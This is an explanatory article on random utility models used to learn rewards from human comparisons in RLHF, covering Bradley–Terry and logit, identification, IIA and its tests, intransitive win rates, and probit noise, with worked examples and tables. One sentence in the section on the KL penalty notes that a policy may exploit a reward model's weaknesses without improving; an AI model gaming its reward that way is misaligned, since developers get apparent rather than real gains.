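# Random Utility Models Beyond Logit for Learning Rewards from Human Comparisons

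## Random utility, the logit model and how a reward is learned from comparisons

A random utility model is a statistical model of how people choose among several options. Each option has a utility, a number for how much the chooser likes it. Part of that number is random, and the chooser takes the option with the highest utility. Economists, transport planners and marketing researchers have used such models since the 1970s to forecast which car people will buy or whether they will take the train to work. Machine-learning researchers use the simplest of them, the logit model, to turn human comparisons of AI-written responses into a reward, a score that they then train a language model to increase.

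Researchers in the older fields found early on that the logit model fails in certain recognisable situations, and they built richer models to handle them. Reward learning researchers have only begun to use those models, and it is not obvious how many of them suit the data that AI developers collect.

### From comparisons to a trained language model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they sample responses from the language model, score them with the reward model and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers now combine RLHF with supervised training on example answers and with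 reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. They use RLHF mostly for style and subtler preferences that are hard to quantify.

Each record in the data contains a prompt, two responses and the preference of the annotator (the person comparing them). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking a current source, and the annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. Developers like this format because comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one, and because qualities such as tone or creativity have no single correct answer to imitate.

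To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer and put in a layer that outputs one number. Call that number $r(x,y)$, the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The language model under training is the policy, $\pi$, a rule that gives each possible response a probability. Training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

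The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the model as it stood before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is. The penalty is needed because reward models are imperfect. Without it, as Liu and colleagues explain, the policy may move far from the reference policy and exploit the reward model's weaknesses without getting any better.

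If the policy can take any form at all, this problem has an exact solution, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Direct preference optimization, which skips the separate reward model, starts from the same formula. The exponential amplifies differences in reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, giving a response a reward one unit higher than another's multiplies its probability relative to the other's by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) also argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that policy training can magnify errors that look minor in the reward model. The choice of statistical model used to turn comparisons into rewards therefore matters.

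### Utility with a random part

A random utility model writes the utility of option $i$ as

$$U_i = V_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

$V_i$ is the systematic utility, the part that is not random, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise. In reward learning, the systematic utility is the reward. Koyejo's Stanford lecture slides, *Human Preference Models*, equate the two terms in the same way.

Researchers have disagreed about what the noise represents. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), psychologists treated individual choice as inherently probabilistic. The economist Daniel McFadden treated each person's choice as deterministic and used the noise to represent what the analyst does not know about the person and the options. Annotation data probably contain both kinds of noise, since the same annotator may answer differently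 on another day and two annotators may have consistently different preferences. A standard reward model combines both in a single noise term, $\varepsilon$.

The logit model follows from one assumption about the noise: the $\varepsilon_i$ are independent draws from the same Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. For the standard Gumbel, the probability of a draw below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. Option $i$ wins with total utility $u$ when its own total lands at $u$ and every rival's total falls below $u$. The density of the first event is $e^{V_i}e^{-u}\exp(-e^{V_i}e^{-u})$, and each rival $j$ falls below $u$ with probability $\exp(-e^{V_j}e^{-u})$. Multiplying these together adds the exponents, and integrating over all values of $u$ gives

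$$P(i) = \int e^{V_i}e^{-u}\exp\!\big(-S e^{-u}\big)\,du = \frac{e^{V_i}}{S}, \qquad S=\sum_j e^{V_j}.$$

This is the softmax of the systematic utilities. With two options, A and B, it reduces to

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(V_A-V_B)}} = \sigma(V_A - V_B),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The two-option case is the Bradley–Terry model. A reward difference of 0 means a 50% chance of winning, a difference of 1 means 73%, 2 means 88% and 3 means 95%. The function that turns a reward difference into a win probability is the link function. Other noise distributions lead to other link functions, so the logistic curve is a modelling choice like any other.

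Fitting the reward model then means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Write $y^+$ for the response the annotator preferred and $y^-$ for the other. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

A comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if the reward model scores the annotator's chosen response one unit above the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one unit below. Training raises the chosen response's reward and lowers the other's in proportion to one minus the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. This is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so choices to which the model gave a low probability move the rewards most. Liu and colleagues point out that when the reward is a weighted sum of features of the text, this is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features.

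### What the comparisons cannot determine

Before estimating a model, economists ask whether its parameter is identified, meaning that unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls identification the defining challenge of work with observational data. Neither the level nor the scale of a reward is identified.

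Comparisons can't identify the absolute level of the rewards, because win probabilities depend only on the differences between them. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves each win probability unchanged. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* that adding a random amount also changes nothing, provided every option receives the same amount. A normalisation fixes the level, for example by setting the reward of one reference response to a known value or making the rewards average zero.

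With a fixed list of responses, the comparisons must also link every response to every other through a chain of wins, a requirement that *ResponseRank* (2025) takes from the classical literature. Otherwise, a response that never lost would get an infinite reward. Reward models for language loosen this requirement by estimating one function of the text for all responses. But annotators normally compare two responses to the same prompt, so the rewards for each prompt can still be shifted by their own arbitrary constant. This does not affect policy training, because a constant shared by all responses to a prompt cancels out of the formula for $\pi^*$. Filtering a dataset by keeping everything with a reward above some threshold is less justified, because the comparisons do not establish how a reward on one prompt relates to a reward on another.

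Scale is a little less intuitive. The general logit formula has a parameter $\mu$ that multiplies every systematic utility, $P(i) = e^{\mu V_i}/\sum_j e^{\mu V_j}$, and that is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the noise. TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*, a guide for transport planners, gives the noise variance as $\pi^2/(6\mu^2)$ (here $\pi$ is the number 3.14…). Setting $\mu = 1$ therefore means a standard deviation of about 1.28, and $\mu = 1/2$ means twice that. Take three responses with rewards 2, 1 and 0:

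| Case | Rewards of A, B, C | Standard deviation of noise | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2, 1, 0 | 1.28 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Rewards and noise doubled | 4, 2, 0 | 2.57 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Rewards doubled, noise unchanged | 4, 2, 0 | 1.28 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |

No amount of choice data could distinguish the first row from the second, so the analyst has to fix the noise by convention. In reward modelling, this convention is implicit. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry reward model from a more general one partly by setting the scale of the logistic noise to one. A reward is therefore measured in units of noise. In the third row, the scale of utility relative to noise is higher, so choices are more consistent.

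Suppose two groups of annotators like a response equally well, but one works carefully and the other hurries. The careful group's choices will be more consistent, and a reward model fitted to them will have larger reward gaps. Koyejo therefore advises normalising the scale before comparing datasets. Doubling every reward at a fixed $\beta$ has the same effect on $\pi^*$ as halving $\beta$, so the annotators' consistency also affects how far the policy moves from the reference during training.

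### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Divide one softmax probability by another and the sum in the denominator drops out:

$$\frac{P(i)}{P(j)} = e^{V_i - V_j}.$$

In the logit model, the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and the logit model is the only random utility model that has it, as Cherapanamjeri and colleagues note. IIA is often false, but it is convenient because it lets an analyst estimate the parameters for two options using only the people who chose one of the two.

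The standard counterexample to the logit model has two options that are nearly the same. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) use "dog", "cat" and "feline" as three guesses at a person's favourite pet. Half the population loves dogs and half loves cats. People offered "dog" and "cat" split evenly, so the logit model gives both words the same reward, and "feline" gets that reward too because it is a synonym for "cat". The model then predicts that each word will be chosen one third of the time when all three are offered. But adding a synonym for "cat" gives dog lovers no reason to switch, so a more plausible split is 1/2 for "dog" and 1/4 for each of the other two. Xu and colleagues obtain this split from a model with two types of people, each picking at random among the words that suit them. Transport planners call this the red bus/blue bus problem. Bierlaire's *Nested logit models*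 works through a version in which the predicted share of travellers going by car falls from 1/2 to 1/3 because the buses come in two colours instead of one.

This problem arises because the logit model draws the noise for each option independently. Someone whose random taste favours "cat" also favours "feline", so the two noise terms should be correlated. Treating them as independent makes the probability of choosing one of the two words too high.

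Near-copies, an awkward special case for transport planners, are routine for language models. Halpern and colleagues explain that a model's responses to a prompt tend to cluster around a few substantive answers, each appearing in many paraphrases, orderings and lengths. Xu and colleagues show that this can distort the learned rewards when annotators choose from more than two responses. They trained a reward model on queries with one response from GPT-3.5, typically concise, and three from GPT-4, typically more informative. The reward model scored GPT-3.5's responses higher even when a large majority of annotators preferred GPT-4's. For example, if 60% of annotators want the informative style and divide evenly among three such responses, each gets 20% of the choices, while the one concise response gets 40%. A logit model fitted to these choices gives the concise style a reward advantage of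 $\ln 2$, about 0.69, although it would lose a head-to-head comparison by 60 to 40. Under these assumptions, the model ranks the two styles in the wrong order for any majority below 75%.

Pairwise data, where every record is a choice between two responses, cannot violate IIA on their own. Testing IIA requires choices from at least two sets that both contain A and B, such as {A, B} and {A, B, C}, and pairwise data have only the first kind. Xu and colleagues describe the flaw as "not pronounced" in ordinary pairwise reward learning.

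Bradley–Terry restricts how the win rates of different pairs relate to one another. Odds multiply along a chain, so if A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. Ten responses have 45 pairwise win rates, and the model has only nine free reward differences with which to match them all. Real win rates may not follow the multiplication rule. If A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 80% and A beats C 60%, no set of rewards fits all three rates, because the rule requires A to beat C 83% of the time.

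Bradley–Terry still produces a ranking in such a case. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons and rewards free to take any value, it ranks responses by their average win rate against the pool of candidates, a rule that voting theorists call the Borda count. In the example, A averages 57.5% against its two rivals and B averages 62.5%, so B gets the higher reward although A beats both rivals head to head. Without C, A would get the higher reward. Adding near-copies of C would favour B still more, because comparisons with C would carry more weight. Duplicates can therefore also distort a reward model trained on pairs, though through a different mechanism, whenever the win rates do not fit the model.

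IIA means different things in choice modelling and social choice theory. In choice modelling, it is the property of choice probabilities defined above. In social choice theory, it is the requirement that a collective decision between two options should not depend on a third. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the social-choice meaning when it reports a violation of IIA in an experiment with synthetic preferences. The policy from RLHF almost never produced option R when B was the only alternative, but almost always produced R once a third option, G, was added. The logit model has the choice-modelling property by construction, but a training pipeline built on it can still violate the social-choice requirement.

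### The richer models and where they came from

Four families of model relax the logit's assumptions:

- The multinomial probit model replaces independent Gumbel noise with jointly normal noise, so that the random utilities of any two options can be correlated.
- Nested logit sorts similar options into groups, or nests, and allows correlation within a nest.
- Generalized extreme value models are a wider family, with logit and nested logit as special cases, that permits other patterns of correlation and keeps a formula for the choice probabilities.
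- Mixed logit lets tastes differ across people, by averaging logit probabilities over a distribution of tastes.

McFadden and Kenneth Train showed that mixed logit can approximate any well-behaved random utility model as closely as one likes. As with probit, its choice probabilities usually have no closed form, so analysts have to simulate them.

The idea behind all of these dates to 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone published a model of comparative judgement with normal noise. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo derived the equations for fitting what is now the Bradley–Terry model before Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered them in 1952. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the softmax form by taking IIA as an axiom. A year later the economist Gerard Debreu objected with an early version of the duplicate-option problem. At about the same time, the economist Jacob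 Marschak recast Thurstone's random stimuli as random utilities.

McFadden wrote in Access Magazine that he drew on psychology from Thurstone, Marschak and Luce to make a practical empirical method. In his 1974 paper on conditional logit, he derived the softmax from a population of people who each maximise their own utility, and he used such models to predict demand for the Bay Area Rapid Transit system before it opened. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits the early departures from logit to Moshe Ben-Akiva, who introduced nested logit in 1973; McFadden, who developed the generalized extreme value family from 1978; and Steven Lerman and Charles Manski, who in 1981 proposed simulating probit probabilities that could not be computed directly. McFadden shared the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics in 2000. Formal tests of IIA also existed by then, including one he had published with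 Jerry Hausman in 1984.

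## Checking whether the logit model misfits the comparisons

Before fitting a richer model, a developer should check whether, and how badly, the logit model misfits the data. Developers can do an easy check using win rates from pairwise data, but they need larger choice sets to test for IIA and context effects.

### Triads of win rates

Take three responses to one prompt and write $p_{12}$ for the share of comparisons in which response 1 beats response 2. Under Bradley–Terry, odds multiply along a chain, so going round all three responses must bring the odds back to one:

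$$p_{12}\,p_{23}\,p_{31} = p_{21}\,p_{32}\,p_{13}.$$

Every random utility model, whatever its noise, meets a looser condition:

$$1 \le p_{12}+p_{23}+p_{31} \le 2.$$

This is because each draw of the utilities puts the three responses in some order, and in any order one or two of the statements "1 beats 2", "2 beats 3" and "3 beats 1" are true. The average number of true statements therefore lies between one and two. The argument assumes that there are no ties and that the same population of annotators judges all three pairs. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) writes the condition as $p_{12}+p_{23}-p_{13}\le 1$. With up to five options, the condition is also sufficient. If every triad satisfies it, some mixture of rankings reproduces all the win rates. With six or more options, further conditions apply.

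Suppose that response 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, each 60% of the time. Bradley–Terry can't fit these probabilities because it requires the product of the three win probabilities to be the same in both directions around the cycle, and here the products are 0.216 and 0.064. A probit model can't fit them either, even with correlated noise, and neither can standard nested logit. In both models, a response wins more than half of its comparisons with another only if its systematic utility is higher, so the cycle would require $V_1>V_2>V_3>V_1$, which is impossible.

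A mixture of annotator types can still produce these rates, because they sum to 1.8, which is below the limit of 2. For example, 80% of annotators could be split equally among the rankings 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, and the other 20% equally among the reversed rankings. Two thirds of the larger group and one third of the smaller group would then prefer 1 to 2, which makes 60% overall, and the same calculation gives 60% for the other two pairs. If each win rate were 70%, the sum would be 2.1, and no combination of tastes and noise could produce those rates.

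Strong stochastic transitivity lies between these two conditions. It requires that if response 1 beats response 2 and 2 beats 3, each at least half the time, then 1 beats 3 at least as often as 1 beats 2 and at least as often as 2 beats 3. Any model with one reward per response and independent, identically distributed noise satisfies it, whatever the link function. The table applies all the conditions to four triads, starting with the A, B, C example from the previous section.

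| $p_{12}$, $p_{23}$, $p_{31}$ | Sum | Can Bradley–Terry fit? | Can any i.i.d. noise fit? | Can correlated normal noise fit? | Can any random utility model fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55%, 80%, 40% | 1.75 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 60%, 60%, 60% | 1.80 | No | No | No | Yes |
| 70%, 70%, 70% | 2.10 | No | No | No | No |
| 90%, 90%, 45% | 2.25 | No | No | No | No |

The last row contains no cycle, since response 1 still beats response 3 by 55 to 45. But if 90% of annotators rank 1 above 2 and 90% rank 2 above 3, at least 80% must rank 1 above 3, so 55% is too low.

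Sampling error limits what a small study can establish. With 100 comparisons per pair, the 60% cycle departs from Bradley–Terry by about 3.4 standard errors. Showing that the 70% cycle exceeds the upper limit of 2 takes much more data, since even about 250 comparisons per pair put the sum only two standard errors above the limit. Preference datasets often have a single comparison per pair, so a developer would usually need a separate study that collects many judgements of each pair from a few fixed responses. The study should also show each pair in both orders, because a habit of favouring the response on the left can distort the win rates.

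Ten responses contain 120 triads, so some will fail by chance. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of language models' film preferences, accounts for this by comparing the number of triads that form cycles with the numbers in two simulations, which cover the same pairs the same number of times. One simulation makes each choice by coin flip, and the other draws choices from the fitted Bradley–Terry model. The second simulation gives the number of cycles to expect if that model is right.

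*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) develops a formal test of whether the whole table of win rates fits the logit model. With $n$ responses and $k$ comparisons per pair, the smallest detectable departure from the model shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{nk}$, so the test can work with only a few comparisons per pair if there are many responses. Makur and Singh set the test's cut-off for real data by permuting the observations.

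Language models, which developers often use in place of human annotators, tend to fail these checks. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models compare every pair within sets of 50 items: jokes, people in driverless-car dilemmas, US cities by population, and isotopes by half-life. They measured how far the win rates violated strong stochastic transitivity, and compared the results with simulations from a single ordering with a freely fitted link function. The violations were larger than in the simulations for every model and task they report, even with the wording and order of presentation held fixed. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

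The size of the failure varied a great deal. The typical excess shortfall was about nine percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the dilemmas and 0.02 points, too small to matter in practice, for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. Chawla and colleagues say their result rejects all random utility models, but they use that name only for models with i.i.d. noise. Correlated noise and mixtures can both violate strong stochastic transitivity. A mixture of several orderings often predicted the choices better than a single ordering. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, though, the fitted mixture put almost all its weight on one ordering, so something other than a mixture probably explains those failures.

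Passing the looser condition is only weak evidence for a utility model. Song and colleagues tested the condition on 20 language models choosing between gambles, under 30 combinations of gambles and question formats. On average, the models passed in 25.2 of the 30 combinations at a temperature of 0.2 and in 28.1 at 2.0. Raising the temperature flattens a model's output probabilities, which pushes every win rate towards 50%, and three rates of 50% sum to 1.5, which satisfies the condition. Careless human annotators would also pass, because their win rates would be close to 50% too.

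### Testing IIA with larger choice sets

Testing IIA is easiest when the developer controls which responses each annotator sees. The developer randomly assigns some annotators to choose from {A, B} and the rest to choose from {A, B, C}, and the analyst compares the odds of A against B in the two groups. In the earlier pet example, adding "feline" moves the odds of "dog" against "cat" from even to 2 to 1. With 400 annotators in each group, that shift would exceed four standard errors.

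Economists rarely get to vary the choice set, so they built tests for data in which everyone chose from the same one. The best known comes from Hausman and McFadden (1981), in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*. The analyst fits a logit model to all the choices, then deletes one option along with everyone who chose it, and fits the model again. If IIA holds, the two sets of estimates should differ only by sampling error. Writing $\hat\theta_f$ for the estimates from the full set and $\hat\theta_r$ for those from the reduced set, the test statistic is

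$$T = (\hat\theta_r-\hat\theta_f)^{\top}\big[\mathrm{cov}(\hat\theta_r)-\mathrm{cov}(\hat\theta_f)\big]^{-1}(\hat\theta_r-\hat\theta_f).$$

Under the logit model, $T$ follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples, usually with one degree of freedom per parameter compared.

Hausman and McFadden applied the test to 1,408 American households that had an electric clothes dryer, a gas dryer or none. When they dropped the households without a dryer, the coefficient on operating cost almost tripled, and the discount rate implied by the estimates fell from about 120% a year to about 40%. With six degrees of freedom, $T$ was 20.9, enough to reject the logit model at the 1% level. Hausman and McFadden warned that the cause could be a poor choice of explanatory variables rather than a failure of IIA. The same ambiguity would arise in reward learning, where a reward that ignores, say, the length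 of a response could fail the test even if the noise were exactly Gumbel.

The Small–Hsiao test compares likelihoods instead of coefficients. The analyst randomly splits the data in half, fits the full logit model to each half, and takes a weighted average of the two sets of estimates. The analyst then deletes an option from the second half, refits the model there, and checks how much better the new estimates fit the remaining choices than the averaged ones do. Splitting the data corrects a bias in an earlier likelihood-ratio test, but the result can change with the random split.

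In Hausman and McFadden's own simulated example, with 1,000 observations, the false-alarm rate almost exactly matched the nominal rate. Later simulations were less favourable. In *New Misspecification Tests for Multinomial Logit Models*, Fok and Paap (2019) generated 10,000 four-option datasets for each of several models and ran each test at the 5% level. They also proposed a new test. Under the logit model, choices between any two options follow a two-option logit. Four options make six such pairs, more than the analyst needs to estimate the parameters, so the test checks whether one set of parameters fits all six. The detection rates in the table use cut-offs adjusted to give 5% false alarms.

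| Test | False alarms, 1,000 choices | False alarms, 10,000 choices | Detects nested logit, 1,000 choices | Detects nested logit, 10,000 choices | Detects mixed logit, 1,000 choices | Detects mixed logit, 10,000 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausman–McFadden | 15% | 8% | 25% | 81% | 7% | 49% |
| Small–Hsiao | 6% | 5% | 10% | 42% | 5% | 15% |
| Fok–Paap, all pairs | 5% | 5% | 80% | 97% | 16% | 66% |

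*Testing for IIA in the Multinomial Logit Model* (Cheng and Long, 2007) also found distorted false-alarm rates in both older tests, according to Fok and Paap. The Hausman–McFadden statistic can even be negative, which is impossible for a chi-squared variable. *Testing for IIA with the Hausman-McFadden Test* (2011) traces this to an improper variance matrix and warns that the same fault can make positive values invalid too. The Fok–Paap test is the best of the three. Passing it is still only weak evidence that annotators have the same tastes, because with 1,000 choices it failed to detect mixed logit 84% of the time.

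These tests are hard to apply to reward models. All of them need the features of the options or the choosers to vary from one choice to the next. If every annotator picks from the same three responses, A, B and C, and the model has only one constant per response, deleting C doesn't change the estimated odds of A against B, so the test cannot reject IIA. The Hausman–McFadden statistic also needs a covariance matrix for the parameters, which is impractical to compute for a network with billions of them. A developer could instead run the tests on a small logit model with a few text features, or vary the choice sets at random and directly compare the odds of A against B across them. The randomised comparison is simpler, and the developer is less likely to mistake a poorly specified reward for a failure of IIA.

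### Context effects and regularity

Psychologists and marketing researchers have catalogued three ways in which an added option changes the odds between the others.

- **Similarity.** A new option takes its share mainly from the options it resembles, as "feline" does from "cat".
- **Attraction.** A new option that is clearly worse than B, but not clearly worse than A, moves choices towards B. Researchers call the new option a decoy.
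- **Compromise.** A new, more extreme option makes one of the existing options the middle one, and choices move towards it.

All three violate IIA, but only those that also violate regularity rule out random utility. Regularity means that adding an option never raises the share of an option already there. *Discrete Choice & Applications* (Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins, 2024) lists it as a property of every random utility model. Someone whose utility for B is the highest of three options would also have picked B from any two that included it, so adding a third option can take choosers away from B but can't bring it new ones.

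The similarity effect is compatible with regularity, and models with correlated utilities can reproduce it. The attraction effect violates regularity when the decoy raises the target's share. Suppose annotators split evenly between responses A and B, and the developer then adds a copy of B with its last paragraph missing. If B's share rises to 60%, no random utility model can fit, including probit, nested logit and mixed logit. If B's share stays at 50% while A loses 5 points to the decoy, the odds of B over A have changed, but a random utility model can still fit.

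*The physics of (ir)rational choice* (2019) describes a classic example of the compromise effect. Buyers split evenly between a cheap camera and a medium one. When the shop added an expensive camera, about half of buyers still chose the medium one, and the rest split between the other two. The paper calls this a violation of regularity, but the medium camera's share didn't rise, so only IIA fails. A random utility model can match these shares if a quarter of buyers rank the expensive camera first and the medium one last, which is an odd but consistent preference.

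Researchers have looked for these effects in language models by running the human experiments on them. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) used the standard decoy design. The control condition offers two comparable products, and the treatment condition adds a third that is worse than one of them. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on choices between job candidates. It found attraction effects in both models, although an initial experiment in which GPT-4 chose between mechanical engineers did not show one. It also found a compromise effect, which was stronger in GPT-4. A badly placed decoy can hide or reverse the attraction effect in people too, so a single failure to find the effect is weak evidence that it is absent.

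In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, which appeared in October 2026, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju ran a much larger test on Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, then made 299,463 calls on three text-classification datasets. For each text, A was the correct label and B the strongest wrong one. They recorded the log-odds of A against B with only those two options on the list, and again after adding a third. The third option was an unrelated label, a random label from the same dataset, a label similar to A, a label similar to B, or a paraphrase of B. They balanced the order of the options and repeated the calls so they could subtract run-to-run noise.

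Every kind of added option changed the odds of A against B. On the two main datasets, among texts where both A and B had a non-negligible probability, the typical shift was between 0.20 and 0.52 in log-odds, the same units as a Bradley–Terry reward. Even an unrelated label that received at most 0.1% of the probability shifted the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.23. An option similar to B took probability from B, which is the similarity effect and the opposite of attraction. Adding a paraphrase of B lowered A's probability only from 65.6% to 64.0%, whereas the logit model predicts a fall to about 49%. The shifts grew with the number of options and reached about 1 in log-odds at 255 options.

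Rajput and colleagues tested a text classifier rather than a judge of AI responses, and they left regularity for later work. Their comparison with two other models is still useful for choosing a judge. A model that scored each option separately and then normalised the scores kept the odds almost fixed, with shifts of 0.01 to 0.03. With a general language model that read the whole list in its prompt, the shifts were 0.70 to 1.10. An ordinary reward model scores each response separately, so its predictions satisfy IIA whether or not the annotators' choices do. A language model that ranks several responses in one prompt can produce labels that depend heavily on which responses were included.

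### What Bradley–Terry recovers when it is wrong

Developers may keep Bradley–Terry after it fails a test, so they need to know what the fitted reward then means. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work this out from the distribution of the data. Let $P(x,a,b)$ be the probability that a record contains prompt $x$ with response $a$ as the winner and response $b$ as the loser. Bradley–Terry can represent the preferences exactly if, and only if, there is a positive function $h$ such that

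$$\frac{P(x,a,b)}{P(x,b,a)} = \frac{h(x,a)}{h(x,b)}$$

for every pair that appears in the data. The reward is then $\log h$. One way to guarantee this is to draw the winner and the loser independently of each other for each prompt, for example from a "good" generator and a "bad" one. The reward is then the logarithm of how much likelier a response is to come from the good generator. Pukdee and colleagues suggest suspicion when someone made the winning response by editing the losing one, because the two are then strongly dependent. A developer can apply this check without any repeated comparisons, simply by knowing how the dataset was made. It is only a warning sign, though, since dependent pairs can still have win rates that Bradley–Terry fits.

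When the condition fails, training finds the closest Bradley–Terry model in a specific sense. Apart from a constant and a scale factor, the expected loss equals

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs compared}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{true win rate}\,\big\|\,\text{fitted win rate}\big)\Big].$$

The average weights each pair by how often annotators compared it, so the choice of pairs affects the fit even when the annotators' preferences stay the same. In the 60% cycle, if annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives every response the same reward and predicts 50% everywhere. If they compare only 1 with 2 and 2 with 3, the model fits both rates perfectly, ranks the responses 1, 2, 3 and predicts that 1 beats 3 about 69% of the time, although annotators would choose 3 over 1 in 60% of comparisons. If they compare only 2 with 3 and 3 with 1, the ranking becomes 2, 3, 1.

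More data does not correct the misfit. Pukdee and colleagues built synthetic preferences that Bradley–Terry could not represent, with a known reward as the closest Bradley–Terry fit. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned reward was close to the known one, but the predicted win rates were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points. The average error was 2.8 points when the preferences followed Bradley–Terry.

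The choice of pairs also matters on real data, even apart from misfit. Pukdee and colleagues trained a linear reward on 10,000 pairs from each of four public preference datasets and tested each reward on UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset. They also computed each training set's connectivity, which measures how well its comparisons distinguish reward functions that disagree about the test responses. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which emphasise safety, had low connectivity, and training on them gave 74% and 75% accuracy. SHP had the highest connectivity and gave 78%. Training on UltraFeedback itself gave 82%, although it had lower connectivity than SHP. It also had larger gaps between the rewards, so connectivity explains only part of the difference in accuracy.

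### When no utility fits

If well-measured win rates break the limit of 2, a developer can model the pairs directly and give up on a single reward per response. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, represent each response as a vector. In two dimensions, the log-odds that $i$ beats $j$ are

$$s_{ij} = v_{i1}v_{j2} - v_{i2}v_{j1},$$

which changes sign when $i$ and $j$ swap places, as log-odds must. Setting the second coordinate to 1 for every response gives $s_{ij} = v_{i1}-v_{j1}$, which is Bradley–Terry with the first coordinate as the reward. Three arrows of length 0.99, pointing 120 degrees apart, reproduce the 70% cycle exactly. With enough dimensions, the model can match any table of win rates strictly between 0 and 1. It still needs only one pass of the network per response, whereas a model that reads two responses together needs one pass per pair. On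 deliberately cyclic data, Zhang and colleagues report near-perfect accuracy, while a Bradley–Terry reward model did about as well as guessing.

A model that can fit any win rates can also fit sampling noise and order effects, so a developer should rule those out first. It covers only pairs, so it can't predict a choice among three responses. It also doesn't provide a single score for policy training to maximise. Zhang and colleagues describe an alternative objective, which is to find the policy that maximises its lowest win rate against any rival policy. Among the three responses in the 70% cycle, that policy produces each one a third of the time.

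## Replacing the logistic noise: probit, unequal noise and unknown link functions

The smallest change to Bradley–Terry is to keep one reward per response and alter only the noise in a comparison. A developer can replace the logistic curve with a normal one, let some comparisons be noisier than others, or estimate the link function from the data. None of these changes can reproduce a cycle of preferences, but they can change the size of the gaps between rewards, and unequal noise can also change the ranking.

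### Normal noise

If the noise on each response is normal with variance 1/2, the difference between two noise terms is standard normal, and

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi(V_A - V_B),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below $z$. This is the binary probit model, the two-option case of Thurstone's model of 1927. It is common in preference learning with Gaussian processes, a method that learns a whole distribution over possible reward functions. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, explain that normal noise lets researchers sample efficiently from that distribution. Neural reward models don't use it, so for them the choice between probit and logit depends on how well each fits.

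Logit and probit rewards are in different units. Dividing logit reward gaps by about 1.7 gives the closest match between the two curves, which then differ by at most about one percentage point. The table shows each model's predicted probability of an upset, where the response with the lower reward wins.

| Reward gap in logit units | Upsets under logit | Upsets under probit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.8% |
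| 2 | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 0.67% | 0.16% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 0.0001% |

At a gap of 1, it would take about 9,000 comparisons of the same pair to tell the two curves apart by two standard errors.

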